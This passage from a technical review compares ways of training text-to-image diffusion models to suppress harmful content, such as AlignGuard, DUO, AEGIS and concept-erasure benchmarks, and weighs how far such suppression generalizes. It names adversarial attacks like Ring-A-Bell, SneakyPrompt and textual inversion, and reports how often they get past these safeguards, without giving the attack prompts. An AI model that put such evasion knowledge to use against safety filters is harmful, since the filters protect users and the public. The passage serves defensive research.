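Before training, the two networks are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. With the changes in the table, the expression inside σ is −500 × (−0.001 − 0.001) = 1. Since σ(1) is 0.73, the loss falls by more than half, to 0.31, although the harmful picture still fits the prompt better than the safe one (0.101 against 0.119). The loss measures how far the generator has moved from the frozen copy, so a low value doesn't guarantee a safe picture.

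The loss would be exactly the same if the error on the safe picture rose by 0.005 and the error on the harmful one rose by 0.007. The difference would again be −0.002, but the generator would have become worse at both pictures. Diffusion-DPO rewards only the gap between the two changes, so a generator can widen that gap partly by getting worse at drawing.

### AlignGuard

The most ambitious use of this loss for safety is AlignGuard, which Liu and colleagues first posted in December 2024 under the name SafetyDPO. Its 723 harmful concepts fall into seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. For each concept, a language model writes short captions that must contain the exact term, then rewrites each caption without the harm. The generator to be trained makes an image from each caption, so the method needs no human artists or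 judges. Liu and colleagues made 23,690 pairs this way and used 15,690 of them for training.

Each example thus has an unsafe and a safe prompt, p^U and p^S, and the two pictures drawn from them, x^U and x^S. AlignGuard adds together two copies of the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{align}}=L_{\text{DPO}}(x^S,x^U,p^U),\qquad L_{\text{con}}=L_{\text{DPO}}(x^S,x^U,p^S)$$

The first trains the generator to prefer the safe picture even when the prompt asks for the harmful one. This teaches it to disobey prompts, so Liu and colleagues add the second to preserve its ability to follow harmless ones.

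The second term, L_con, may also push the generator at least somewhat toward learning from the picture, because the two terms together favor the same picture under both prompts. Suppose a generator could learn either to draw something milder whenever a listed word appears or to draw less blood whatever the prompt says. Both rules reduce L_align. Only the rule about blood also reduces L_con, because the safe prompt contains no listed word but the bloody picture is still the rejected one.

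Still, AlignGuard's training uses the prompt both to generate the images and as an input to the loss. A model that learned a rule based on the listed words would meet most of the training objective.

Liu and colleagues found that performance fell as they added concepts. They attribute this to context, since a knife is harmless in a kitchen scene but not in a scene of harassment. They therefore train a separate LoRA for each of the seven categories and then merge them. To do this, they run 100 unsafe prompts through each LoRA and record which one most often has the strongest response at each position in the matrices. The merged LoRA uses that LoRA's weights at that position.

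A good part of the result comes from merging rather than from training on images. The merged LoRA has an unsafe rate of 0.07 on AlignGuard's own test prompts, down from 0.51 for the original generator. Merging the same seven LoRAs by simple averaging gives 0.14, with slightly better ordinary pictures. A single LoRA trained on all the categories at once reportedly averages 0.16, though its seven category rates average closer to 0.20.

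### Why the preferred picture should match

AlignGuard's best evidence for the image-based view comes from an ablation, which repeats the training with one part changed. Liu and colleagues replaced the safe picture with either a plain black frame, the closest equivalent to a refusal, or the unsafe picture under a warning sign. They also tried training without L_con. CLIP scores here are multiplied by 100.

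| Training | Unsafe rate | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Black frame as preferred picture | 0.21 | 85.38 | 31.22 |
| Warning sign as preferred picture | 0.16 | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Paired safe picture, without L_con | 0.16 | 74.82 | 30.78 |
| Paired safe picture, with L_con | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

The DPO loss may explain this. In a matched pair, both pictures might show the same street and the same two men, with blood only in the rejected picture. If training makes the generator worse at drawing streets, the error rises by about the same amount for both pictures, and the two increases cancel in the loss. Drawing less blood raises the error mainly for the rejected picture, which lowers the loss. A matched pair therefore directs training towards the difference between the two pictures.

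With a black frame, everything differs. The generator can lower the loss by getting worse at men, at streets or at daylight, and the sharp rise in FID suggests that it did some of this. The warning sign has the opposite problem. To the extent that the unsafe picture remains visible under the sign, the harm appears in both pictures and cancels, and what the generator learns to prefer is the sign. This would explain why ordinary pictures survived so well while twice as much harm remained. (Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation, and a black frame may simply be a hard thing for a small LoRA to produce.)

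Leaving out L_con also more than doubled the unsafe rate, even though the term's stated purpose is to protect harmless pictures. This makes sense if L_con also discourages the harmful picture under every prompt.

The pairs may be less well matched than this assumes. The language model is instructed to turn the unsafe caption into a very positive sentence, which can be the opposite of the original. A picture of a fight could be paired with one of a reconciliation, with different faces, gestures and lighting. Park and colleagues tried swapping unsafe words for safe ones and found that the new picture often changed in unrelated ways. If the pairs differ this much, the generator may learn to draw cheerful scenes, which would remove some of the harm as a side effect.

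The ablation also changed only the pictures and used the same kind of unsafe prompt in each version. The results show that the choice of preferred picture matters, but they can't show that the suppression would hold if the prompts were reworded.

Liu and colleagues' figures hardly support their further claim that AlignGuard benefits from more data. With 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, the unsafe rate was 0.10, 0.16, 0.17 and 0.07. The generator became less safe as the data increased from 10% to 50%, and only the full set did better than the smallest one. The CLIP score was about 27 in the three smaller runs and 32 in the full run, which means that the smaller runs all damaged the generator to a similar degree while the full run hardly damaged it. The amount of data does not easily explain this pattern, so something else may have differed between the runs. The experiment gives little reason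 to expect that a longer list of concepts would by itself make the suppression more general.

### Training with less text

Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), which Park and colleagues posted in July 2024, goes further in removing words from the training. It makes each pair by generating an unsafe picture, adding noise until only the coarse layout remains, and then removing the noise while steering away from the harm to produce a safe picture. Because both pictures share a layout, they match more closely than two pictures generated from separate prompts. For nudity, Park and colleagues made 256 pairs and used a detector to check that only the unsafe picture in each pair contained nudity.

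DUO then applies Diffusion-DPO, with two changes. It leaves the cross-attention layers alone, so that the suppression depends less on the prompt. It also adds a term that keeps the generator's output unchanged when the input is pure noise x_T:

$$L_{\text{prior}}=\lVert\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_T)-\epsilon_\theta(x_T)\rVert^2$$

Pure noise contains no picture, so this term preserves the generator's general ability without also preserving its ability to make harmful images. Without the term, ordinary pictures became unrecognizable at low values of β, which is a risk when a loss rewards only the gap between two errors.

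DUO's loss, as Park and colleagues write it, contains no prompt, but text still enters the training. The network in Stable Diffusion 1.4 always receives a text embedding, even if only that of an empty prompt. The training pictures are generated from prompts, and for nudity the prompt is a single word. The frozen cross-attention layers also still pass prompt information into the layers that DUO trains.

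Park and colleagues attacked the trained generator with Ring-A-Bell, textual inversion and SneakyPrompt, which alters blocked prompts slightly. For nudity, DUO prevented the harm in nearly 90% of cases under every attack, and FID on ordinary captions rose only slightly, from 13.52 to between 13.59 and 13.65. In tests by Lu and colleagues, UCE and ESD-x had done worst against textual inversion. DUO resisted it with a lower β, which lets the generator move further from the original, but the pictures it produced under this attack were completely corrupted. Park and colleagues report that textual inversion was hard to block in any other way. The corrupted pictures don't show that the generator has learned to separate nudity from the rest of the scene, although they are harmless.

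DUO needed little data. Park and colleagues varied the number of nudity image pairs from 1 to 1,024, and using more than 64 did not significantly improve results under the Ring-A-Bell attack. If a few dozen pairs are enough, the generator has probably learned something visual that many nude pictures share.

A single LoRA didn't handle violence well, so Park and colleagues split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, trained a LoRA on each and merged them. The result still blocked less harm than for nudity, and small changes in β had larger effects on ordinary pictures. They attribute this to violence being more abstract and complex, which raises the question of what "the harm itself" means in the image-based view. Nudity is largely a matter of what is visible, but guns and blood are only common signs of violence, and a generator can learn to avoid them without learning to avoid violence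 itself.

SafeGen, another method from 2024, uses image pairs without preference optimization. According to Park and colleagues, it trains the generator to produce blurred versions of unsafe pictures. In *AEGIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe SafeGen's released weights as a fine-tuning of the self-attention layers, which do not use the prompt directly, but elsewhere they say that it suppresses particular tokens in cross-attention. If the first description is right, SafeGen is about as close to image-based suppression as trained-in safety gets. Park and colleagues object that training on blurred pictures can harm the generator's other abilities, and that a blur is a less selective signal than a matched safe picture. But in Huang and colleagues' tests, SafeGen's ordinary pictures were about as good as the original generator's.

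### Do differently worded prompts meet inside the network?

If image-based suppression is to work for unfamiliar wordings, different prompts for the same harm must lead to similar activity somewhere in the network. Huang and colleagues tested this directly. They worked with indirect prompts, which lead to harmful pictures without containing an explicit term for the harm, and looked for the attention heads involved. (A head is one of several units that run in parallel within an attention layer.)

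For each harm, the researchers wrote a reference prompt that names it. As the generator worked on other prompts, they measured how closely each head's output resembled its output for the reference prompt. Early in the process, indirect prompts scored much like harmless ones, but around the middle they began to score like openly harmful ones. A regression that keeps only the most useful measurements picked out the heads that best separated indirect prompts from harmless ones. For violence, about a tenth of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the regression's total weight.

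Next, Huang and colleagues tested these heads on prompts from I2P, which they hadn't used to select the heads. They took the 20 strongest responses from each of the top five heads. For both nudity and violence, all 100 were responses to unsafe prompts. For five random heads, the counts were 63 for nudity and 56 for violence.

Finally, they built AEGIS, which pushes the output of the selected heads away from the reference prompt while the generator runs. The table shows the unsafe rate for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, in percent. MMA-Diffusion is another automated attack, and AdvUnlearn trains only the text encoder, using prompts chosen to defeat it.

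| Method | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | Indirect prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 73 | 94 | 98 |
| SafeGen | 16 | 4 | 23 | 24 |
| AdvUnlearn | 3 | 8 | 1 | 17 |
| AEGIS | 2 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

Huang and colleagues selected the heads using only indirect prompts, but the suppression also worked on the other kinds. On FLUX, where they had to select new heads, the suppression was much weaker. The nudity rate fell by 54% on indirect prompts, 64% on I2P, 81% on MMA-Diffusion and 45% on Ring-A-Bell. Even on FLUX, the suppression was not consistently weaker for kinds of prompts they hadn't used to select the heads.

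AEGIS changes no weights, so this is not trained-in safety, and the direction it steers away from comes from a written prompt. The test does support a premise of the image-based view, which is that prompts with little wording in common produce similar activity at some places in the network, and that suppression there works on all of them. Training on images might find such places, but the AEGIS experiment doesn't show that it does.

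In the other rows, SafeGen reduced nudity by 76% on indirect prompts, a good result for a method trained on pictures. AdvUnlearn, which doesn't change the image network, reduced it by 83%, although it lowered the quality of ordinary pictures more. Training on text can therefore carry over to indirect prompts too, so success on these prompts doesn't by itself show that a generator has learned the visual harm.

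### What a generator may learn in place of the harm

The DPO loss rewards any change that separates preferred pictures from rejected ones, whether or not the change relates to harm. In a large dataset, the two groups can differ in ways nobody intended.

DETONATE, a dataset of about 100,000 image pairs, shows how training on images might teach the harm itself. Prasad, Borah and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Benchmark for Text-to-Image Alignment and Kernelized Direct Preference Optimization*. It covers hatred related to race, gender and disability, and its prompts are hateful posts from public platforms. Generators drew ten pictures for each prompt, then human annotators and a model that reads images picked a hateful one to reject and a non-hateful one to prefer.

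This design is better than AlignGuard's in one respect. Both pictures in a pair come from the same prompt, so the wording doesn't indicate which one is preferred. But two pictures drawn independently from one prompt can differ in their people, setting and colors as well as in hatefulness. If the hateful pictures more often show members of the targeted group, a generator could lower its loss by drawing that group less often. A detector would then flag fewer images as hateful, but the group's reduced presence would be a new kind of harm.

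The pictures also come from several generators, including Midjourney and SDXL. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this can introduce stylistic quirks and demographic skew, and they rely on human checking to limit the effect. Before training, they keep only the regions they consider most relevant in each picture. If the cropping tends to look different for hateful and non-hateful pictures, the generator being trained has another cue unrelated to hate.

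None of this proves that a generator trained on DETONATE learned the wrong thing. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO lowered SDXL's toxicity score from 0.31 to 0.19, and the best of Prasad and colleagues' variants, which also compare embeddings of the prompt and the pictures, lowered it to 0.12. But the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so a generator that relied on unintended cues could have scored just as well. It is also unclear how separate the two sets of prompts were, since Prasad and colleagues report a held-out set of 25,000 prompts, about the size of the whole collection.

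### Pictures that come from prompts

Critics of the image-based view can also object more generally that the training pictures come from prompts, so they reflect what those prompts happen to ask for. AlignGuard's unsafe pictures were generated from short English captions that contain one of 723 listed terms. DUO's 256 unsafe pictures for violence come from four short prompts, three of which begin with "a man", so three quarters of the pictures should show a man. The training pictures include very little violence of any other kind.

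A request in another language, or in unusual words, may produce a picture with different people, clothes and surroundings. If suppression learned from images fails on that picture, the cause would be the picture's unfamiliar appearance. To an outside observer, the failure would look the same as if the safety training depended on the wording of the request.

Defenders can reply that a picture doesn't reveal which prompt produced it. Different prompts can give nearly the same picture, and a single prompt gives many, because each starts from different noise. A generator that has learned what blood looks like from English captions should therefore recognize it in a picture made from a Hindi prompt. Defenders can also cite results from attacks that remove the obvious words. Under one such attack, Ring-A-Bell, AlignGuard's unsafe rate was 0.12, compared with 0.43 for ESD-u and 0.67 for the original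 generator.

The reply is convincing for harms that look much the same everywhere. Nudity is probably one of these, which fits with DUO's success with 64 pairs. The reply is less convincing for harassment or hate, where the harm depends on how the people in a picture relate to each other or on what a symbol means to viewers. A few thousand pictures from English captions may cover only a small part of what these harms can look like.

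It is also unclear how much AlignGuard relied on its prompts. Liu and colleagues varied the preferred picture and kept the captions. The reverse experiment would keep the picture pairs and replace the captions with empty prompts or with captions in another language. If the suppression were just as strong and broad, it would be hard to argue that the generator had learned it from the words.

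## The view that suppression cannot cover a harm without damaging what resembles it

People who hold the third view accept that suppression can spread beyond the training prompts, but they doubt that it can spread only to harmful things. On this view, whatever makes a generator suppress unlisted kinds of nudity also makes it worse at drawing swimmers and marble statues. Closed-form edits such as UCE have this side effect by construction, and people who hold the third view think every other method has it too, including training on images.

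### An attempt to prove the trade-off

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, trace the problem to the way generators represent concepts. They run Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a prompt, stop halfway and average the output of one cross-attention layer into a single vector. The vectors of all prompts that produce a horse make up the horse's region. They widen each region by a small radius and define the entanglement of a target concept as the share of its region that other concepts also occupy:

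$$\kappa=\frac{\text{vol}(R_{\text{target}}\cap R_{\text{others}})}{\text{vol}(R_{\text{target}})}$$

Nobody can compute such volumes directly in so many dimensions, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples. They put each concept word into the same 50 sentences and count how many of the target's vectors lie close to a vector of some related concept. "Close" means within the median distance between pairs of the target's own vectors. The estimates are 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

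Their theorem sets a minimum for the side effects of erasure:

$$\gamma\ \ge\ \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

Here ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the target still appears, and γ is the average shift in the vectors of prompts about other concepts. L limits how fast the probability of drawing the target can change as a prompt's vector moves.

The proof starts with a prompt that always produced a horse. After erasure, it produces one with probability at most ε, so the probability has dropped by at least 1 − ε and the vector must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. With ε = 0.05 and Wang and colleagues' estimate of 0.174 for L, that is about 5.5 units. Since other concepts occupy 81% of the horse's region, their prompts must also move, by an average of at least 0.81 × 5.5 = 4.4 units.

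The weakest step in the argument is the one from horses to other concepts. If L limits how fast the probability changes, a prompt that always produces a horse and a prompt that never does must already be at least 1/L = 5.7 units apart. Erasure doesn't have to move anything further than that, so a donkey prompt could in principle stay where it is. Wang and colleagues close this gap by assuming that the minimum shift also applies throughout the widened region. In an appendix, they also assume that at least a share κ of all prompts about other concepts fall in the overlap. But κ is a share of the horse's region, not of the other concepts' regions, so even if donkeys and zebras cover most of the horse's region, teapot prompts still fall outside it.

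The theorem is therefore more useful as a precise statement of the third view than as a proof of it, and most of the evidence for that view has to come from the experiments.

### What counts as a neighbor

Wang and colleagues erased each of the five concepts with 13 methods. They then used a classifier to check for the target concept in images generated from prompts that named it and from indirect prompts, which mention only things associated with it, such as a jockey and a racetrack. They also used the classifier to check whether the generator could still draw neighboring concepts. The table gives average percentages for seven of the methods. SEOT and SLD do not change the model's weights, so they are not safety training.

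| Method | Target gone, named prompts | Target present, indirect prompts | Neighbors preserved, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 58.7 | 100.0 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 20.9 | 80.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

None of the 13 methods averaged both more than 90% on the first measure and more than 80% on the last. This looks like a trade-off, but its size varies by method. RECE and STEREO suppress the target about equally well, but RECE preserves three times as much related content.

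The choice of neighbors makes the result much harder to interpret. For "dog" they are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, all of which are dogs. The theorem's definition of robust erasure requires that no prompt produces a dog, so a generator that meets it can't draw labradors. STEREO preserved only 1.8% of the dog's neighbors, which Wang and colleagues count as severe damage, but a developer who wanted no dogs would call it a success. The same problem applies to the horse's neighbors mare, stallion and foal, and to every neighbor of "snake", one of five extra targets tested with fewer methods.

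"Cat" is a fairer test, because four of its five neighbors are lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah, which a developer might well want to keep. The original generator drew a recognizable cat for 96% of the indirect prompts. AdvUnlearn cut this to zero and preserved 72% of the neighbors. STEREO cut it to 7% and preserved 28%. Both methods still did some damage, but AdvUnlearn did less, even though it suppressed cats more thoroughly.

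Wang and colleagues also report that damage grows with entanglement. For STEREO, preservation falls steadily as entanglement rises, from 32% for castle to 1.8% for dog. ESD does not show this pattern. It preserved neighbors best for dog, the most entangled target (94%), and worst for bear (58%). The five extra targets weakly support the predicted trend. Averaged over four methods, preservation fell from 65.0% for snake (κ = 0.37) to 58.8% for car (κ = 0.83).

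The shift that the theorem bounds also differs from the damage a user would see. When the target was "castle", ESD moved the neighbors' vectors by 128 units and STEREO by only 76, yet ESD preserved 83% of the neighbors and STEREO 32%. A large shift can evidently be harmless, so a lower bound on the shift doesn't guarantee a lower bound on the damage.

Damage near the target also occurs in newer generators. On FLUX, ESD preserved only 38% of the neighbors of "cat" and 41% of those of "castle", while unrelated concepts stayed above 95%. By the same estimate, FLUX's T5 encoder separated all five targets from their neighbors, so the damage doesn't seem to come from poor separation in the encoder. Wang and colleagues couldn't measure entanglement inside FLUX itself, and none of their targets on any generator was a harmful concept.

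### One cat and ten objects

In *Erasing More Than Intended*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts that separates two kinds of relatives for each erased concept. For "cat", the variants are kinds of cat, which should disappear too, and the neighbors are wild animals, which should stay. They generated at least 100 pictures per concept with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and classified them with CLIP. They tested five erasure methods, including two not yet described here. Receler adds small eraser layers after the cross-attention layers and trains them against prompts designed to bring the concept back, and MACE combines a closed-form edit with a LoRA for each concept. The table shows the share of pictures that CLIP recognized as the requested animal.

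| Method | Cat | Kitten | Tabby | British Shorthair | Lynx | Tiger | Panther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| ESD | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| UCE | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Receler | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| MACE | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
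| AdvUnlearn | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

Two unrelated concepts, a house and a hot air balloon, stayed at 1.00 under every method.

ESD keeps tigers at 0.94 but lets through 0.29 of the kittens and 0.47 of the British Shorthairs. Receler removes nearly all the cats, but also most of the tigers. This trade-off appears to fit the third view, but the tiger result makes ESD look more selective than it is. ESD halved the rate for panthers, from 0.84 to 0.42, about the same effect it had on British Shorthairs. Judging by those two animals, ESD didn't distinguish a kind of cat from a different species.

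AdvUnlearn doesn't fit the pattern. It suppressed tabbies and British Shorthairs more than ESD did and also preserved more panthers, but it failed to suppress most of the kittens. If suppression weakened with distance from "cat", kittens should have been among the most suppressed.

Whether Receler's result counts as damage depends on what the developer wanted. Amara and colleagues treat tigers as harmless. A developer who wanted no cats of any size would see the drop from 1.00 to 0.27 as successful generalization from one word to a new species. Examining the generator can't show which description is right, and the same is true for a real harm whose boundaries are disputed.

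Results for one animal also can't show whether the pattern is general. Amara and colleagues publish averages for ten objects, which we can compare with the cat results. The next table gives relative reductions in percent, calculated from their rates. A large reduction is good for variants but bad for neighbors.

| Method | Variants of "cat" | Neighbors of "cat" | Variants of ten objects | Neighbors of ten objects |
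|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 33 | 18 | 24 | 3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 51 | 10 | 57 | 24 |
| ESD | 61 | 24 | 44 | 22 |
| MACE | 67 | 28 | 58 | 22 |
| Receler | 93 | 81 | 78 | 23 |

Over the ten objects, ESD and Receler damaged the neighbors about equally, although Receler suppressed far more of the variants. Four of the five methods fall between 22% and 24% on neighbors, while their suppression of variants ranges from 44% to 78%. Only UCE, which suppresses and damages least, still supports the idea that damage rises steadily with suppression.

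There are also reasons to be cautious about these averages. Receler heavily damaged the neighbors of goats and seals, so either it barely affected the neighbors of the other seven objects or the two sets of figures don't match. CLIP also distinguishes such close categories imperfectly. After ESD erased "seal", CLIP recognized more seals than before, 0.68 against 0.53. Recognizable images can also be distorted. When UCE erased "cat", a score for freedom from visible distortions fell from 87.7 to 72.4 for the related animals, slightly lower than under AdvUnlearn.

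The damage also depends on how the concepts are related. EraseBench includes pairs that go together without looking alike, such as lock and key or sun and moon. For these pairs, UCE cut the figure for other words for the erased concept from 89.8% to 31.4%, but the figure for the partner concept fell only from 88.5% to 86.1%. This suggests that the difficulty is with things that look alike rather than with association in general.

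### Drawing the boundary by hand

In a test by Amara and colleagues, telling the generator to preserve related concepts reduced the damage to them but weakened the suppression. They erased "cat" again while adding tigers, panthers and other relatives to the list of concepts to preserve. Images of these animals improved, though they stayed somewhat distorted, and cats began to reappear, more so with each addition.

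Erasing a concept together with its variants produced cleaner pictures of neighboring concepts than erasing the concept alone, with a distortion score of 78.3 against 71.9 (higher is better). Adding unrelated concepts gave no such gain (71.4). The improvement from adding variants fits poorly with the third view, which predicts that wider suppression should do more damage. Perhaps training on several examples of a category defines its boundary more precisely.

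A developer can also choose what the generator draws in place of an erased concept. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, using 25 concepts in five groups, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. They erased one concept at a time, generated 500 pictures of every concept and used an image classifier to see which concepts the generator now drew less well.

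When the replacement was an empty prompt, erasing a concept mainly damaged similar concepts. Erasing "English springer" hurt the other four dog breeds and left most other concepts alone. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small bell tower), which the generator already drew badly and which got worse whichever concept Bui and colleagues erased. Erasing one concept could also hurt a second more than erasing the second hurt the first. Erasing "nudity" or "gun" had little effect on the 25 concepts, but this is weak evidence that erasing them is safe, because none of the 25 resembles a nude or a gun.

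The damage to the group depended on which concept replaced the erased one. A synonym did the least damage but erased almost nothing. An unrelated concept did about as much damage as the empty prompt. In all five groups, the best replacement was a close relative that isn't a synonym, such as another spaniel in place of the springer. Turning one into the other takes only a small change to the generator.

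Bui and colleagues automated the choice in a method called Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE). With $c_e$ for the concept to erase, $c_t$ for its replacement, θ for the original generator and θ′ for the one in training, it solves

$$\min_{\theta'}\max_{c_t}\ \lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_\theta(c_t)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_t)-\epsilon_\theta(c_t)\rVert^2$$

Training minimizes both terms, while the search for a replacement maximizes them. The first term is large when the replacement differs from the erased concept, which rules out synonyms. The second is large when training disturbs the replacement itself, which favors close relatives of the erased concept. The search can also blend several concepts into one replacement.

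In tests that erased five classes of object and kept five others, AGE removed 95.7% of the unwanted objects, and the generator still drew the others 95.6% of the time, compared with 97.6% originally. UCE removed all of the unwanted objects, but the generator then drew the others only 49.5% of the time. AGE therefore reduced the trade-off between removal and preservation rather than just striking a different balance. However, the ten classes are easy to tell apart, so the test measures general damage, not the harder problem of separating closely related concepts.

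For nudity, AGE used replacements such as "model", "drawing" and "toy". A detector found exposed body parts in 1.53% of its pictures, compared with 2.36% for ESD and 3.42% for UCE, and its ordinary pictures also scored better. But AGE left more bare feet than the other methods did. Bui and colleagues explain that the replacements were still closely related to feet but much less so to breasts or genitals, so the method treated some kinds of exposed skin differently from others.

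A close replacement is less suitable when the aim is to suppress variants that nobody listed. Replacing the springer with another spaniel preserves the model's ability to draw other breeds, which is good only if those breeds are harmless. If a developer wanted to block all dogs but had named only the springer, the model could still draw the others.

Wang and colleagues' comparison includes CPE, another method designed to protect neighbors, which trains small gates inside the generator to act only on the target. CPE removed the target from 99.6% of prompts that named it and preserved 71.9% of the neighbors. STEREO matched that suppression but preserved only 18.0% of the neighbors. Careful design can evidently prevent most, but not all, of the damage an aggressive method causes.

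### Losses that the usual scores miss

Any claim that the trade-off has shrunk depends on how researchers measure the damage. Most use FID and the CLIP score, which can miss errors in detail. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used TIFA, which checks whether each picture matches the objects, numbers, colors and relationships in its prompt.

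DES, a method that retrains only the text encoder, lowered the TIFA score from 76.3 to 71.6, and by 13.0% for prompts about food. The damage seems minimal on two other metrics, since the FID improved from 17.23 to 16.23 and the CLIP score fell only from 26.5 to 25.5. AdvUnlearn, which does well in the neighbor tests above, scored only 63.1 on TIFA.

Yousaf and colleagues attribute the losses to crowding among the embeddings. For B harmless prompts with embeddings $z_i$ of length 1 and mean $\bar z$, they define the spread as

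$$S=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2$$

and divide the value after safety training by the value before it. The ratio was 0.80 for DES and 0.72 for AdvUnlearn, which also lost more on TIFA. Within DES, food had the lowest ratio of any category, 0.68, and the largest loss. When embeddings crowd together, "two dogs" and "three dogs" become harder for the image network to tell apart. Safety training also changed which prompts were each other's closest neighbors, and the categories with the most reshuffling lost the most accuracy.

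These losses don't fit the third view neatly. TIFA covers everyday subjects, and food doesn't obviously resemble nudity. If similarity to the harm determined the damage, food should have been unaffected. The crowding looks more like general damage from retraining the encoder, which a better training objective might prevent.

Yousaf and colleagues' method, SAGE, is meant to do that. It adds two penalties to DES, one when the spread falls below its original value and one when prompts that used to be similar drift apart. The TIFA score rose to 75.4, close to the original 76.3, while attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.6% for the original generator. So most of this hidden damage wasn't necessary for safety. The TIFA score doesn't measure whether the generator still draws the harmless pictures that most resemble harmful ones, such as statues and swimmers.

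### From animals to harms

EraseBench is the only one of these studies to pair sensitive concepts with specific lookalikes, such as nudity with the Venus de Milo, fights with boxing, and blood with veins. But Amara and colleagues report only a combined score for these concepts, the harmonic mean of how well a method removes the concept, removes its variants and preserves the lookalikes. For the group that contains nudity, guns, bikinis and fights, UCE scored 62.6, AdvUnlearn 58.3 and Receler 56.3.

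A combined score can't settle a dispute about a trade-off, because very different results can produce the same number. In EraseBench's tests on artists' styles, ESD and AdvUnlearn both scored 47.7, but ESD left 61.9% of the variants and 40.3% of the neighbors, while AdvUnlearn left 37.4% of the variants and 27.4% of the neighbors. Separate figures for nudity would show whether a generator that stopped drawing naked bodies could still draw the Venus de Milo.

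## How a test can tell the three views apart

Separate results for naked bodies and for the Venus de Milo would test the third view, which predicts a trade-off, but wouldn't help researchers choose between the word-based and image-based views. To do that, they have to change the words of a request while keeping the picture the same, and vice versa. In most test sets, both change together.

### What each view predicts

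| What changes | Word-based view | Image-based view | Trade-off view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out concept | Suppression holds if the new word's embedding is close to a trained one | Suppression holds if the new picture looks like the training pictures | Suppression holds only if harmless lookalikes suffer too |
| Paraphrase | Suppression weakens as the embedding moves away | Suppression holds | Suppression holds for every wording only at a cost to lookalikes |
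| Language | Suppression weakens where the encoder separates the languages | Suppression holds if the picture is similar | As for paraphrases |
| Image input | Suppression fails when the harm enters without text | Suppression holds | As for paraphrases |
| Harmless neighbor | Damage falls on prompts with similar wording | Damage falls on similar pictures, less so if the training pairs match well | Damage grows as suppression spreads |

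A single result rarely shows which of these predictions is right. For example, the developer who wants no cats of any size might train a generator on house cats, lions and tigers, and find that it also refuses to draw "a small whiskered pet that purrs". This refusal fits the image-based view, but CLIP may give the phrase an embedding close to that of "cat", in which case the refusal fits the word-based view too.

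A second prompt, "a hairless cat", contains a trained word but asks for an animal that looks little like the training pictures. If the word-based view is right, the generator should suppress the hairless cat at least as reliably as the purring pet. If the image-based view is right, it should suppress the purring pet more reliably.

Harmless prompts can separate the views in the same way. Cat's cradle, a game played with a loop of string, has the word "cat" in its name, but a picture of it contains no cat. A fox looks somewhat like a cat but has an unrelated name. If the generator gets worse at drawing cat's cradle, that suggests it learned a word, while getting worse at drawing foxes suggests it learned an appearance too broadly.

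The trade-off view predicts that any safety training against house cats that also blocks images of lynxes will damage images of foxes. A method that blocked lynxes without damaging foxes would refute the strict version of this view. Several methods that failed to do this would be much weaker evidence for the view, because another method might succeed. The developer has to decide which animals count as harmless before seeing the results, because losing tigers could count as either damage or success.

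Image inputs can test the generator without the word "cat" appearing anywhere. But if the generator starts from a photograph of a cat with only a little noise added, the cat is already there, and even a generator that had never seen a cat might return it more or less intact. A fair test uses several amounts of noise and gives the same inputs to the version of the generator from before its safety training.

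### Holding out concepts

The usual way to test a trained model is to set aside some of the data at random. Liu and colleagues did this with AlignGuard's pairs, keeping 8,000 of them for testing, and both parts cover the same 723 concepts. That makes an average of about 22 training pairs and 11 test pairs per concept. "Riot" is one of these concepts, so a test caption about a riot may be new, but the generator has probably trained on a couple of dozen others. A good score on this test set shows that the suppression carries over to new sentences. It can't show that it carries over to new harms. (For that, Liu and colleagues made a separate set of prompts from 200 further concepts.)

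The CoPro dataset is better designed for this purpose. *Latent Guard* (2024), by several of the researchers who later built AlignGuard, introduced it with 723 harmful concepts and 226,104 safe and unsafe prompts. AlignGuard reused the concepts, but Liu and colleagues give CoPro's size as 56,526 prompts. That is exactly a quarter of 226,104, so they probably counted only one of several versions of each prompt.

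CoPro reserves some of its concepts for evaluation, so the image generator never trains on them. It also has a synonym set, in which a language model has replaced the concept word in each prompt with a synonym. An image generator that handles the synonyms but fails on the reserved concepts has learned the listed harms and little beyond them, while one that fails on both depends on the listed words.

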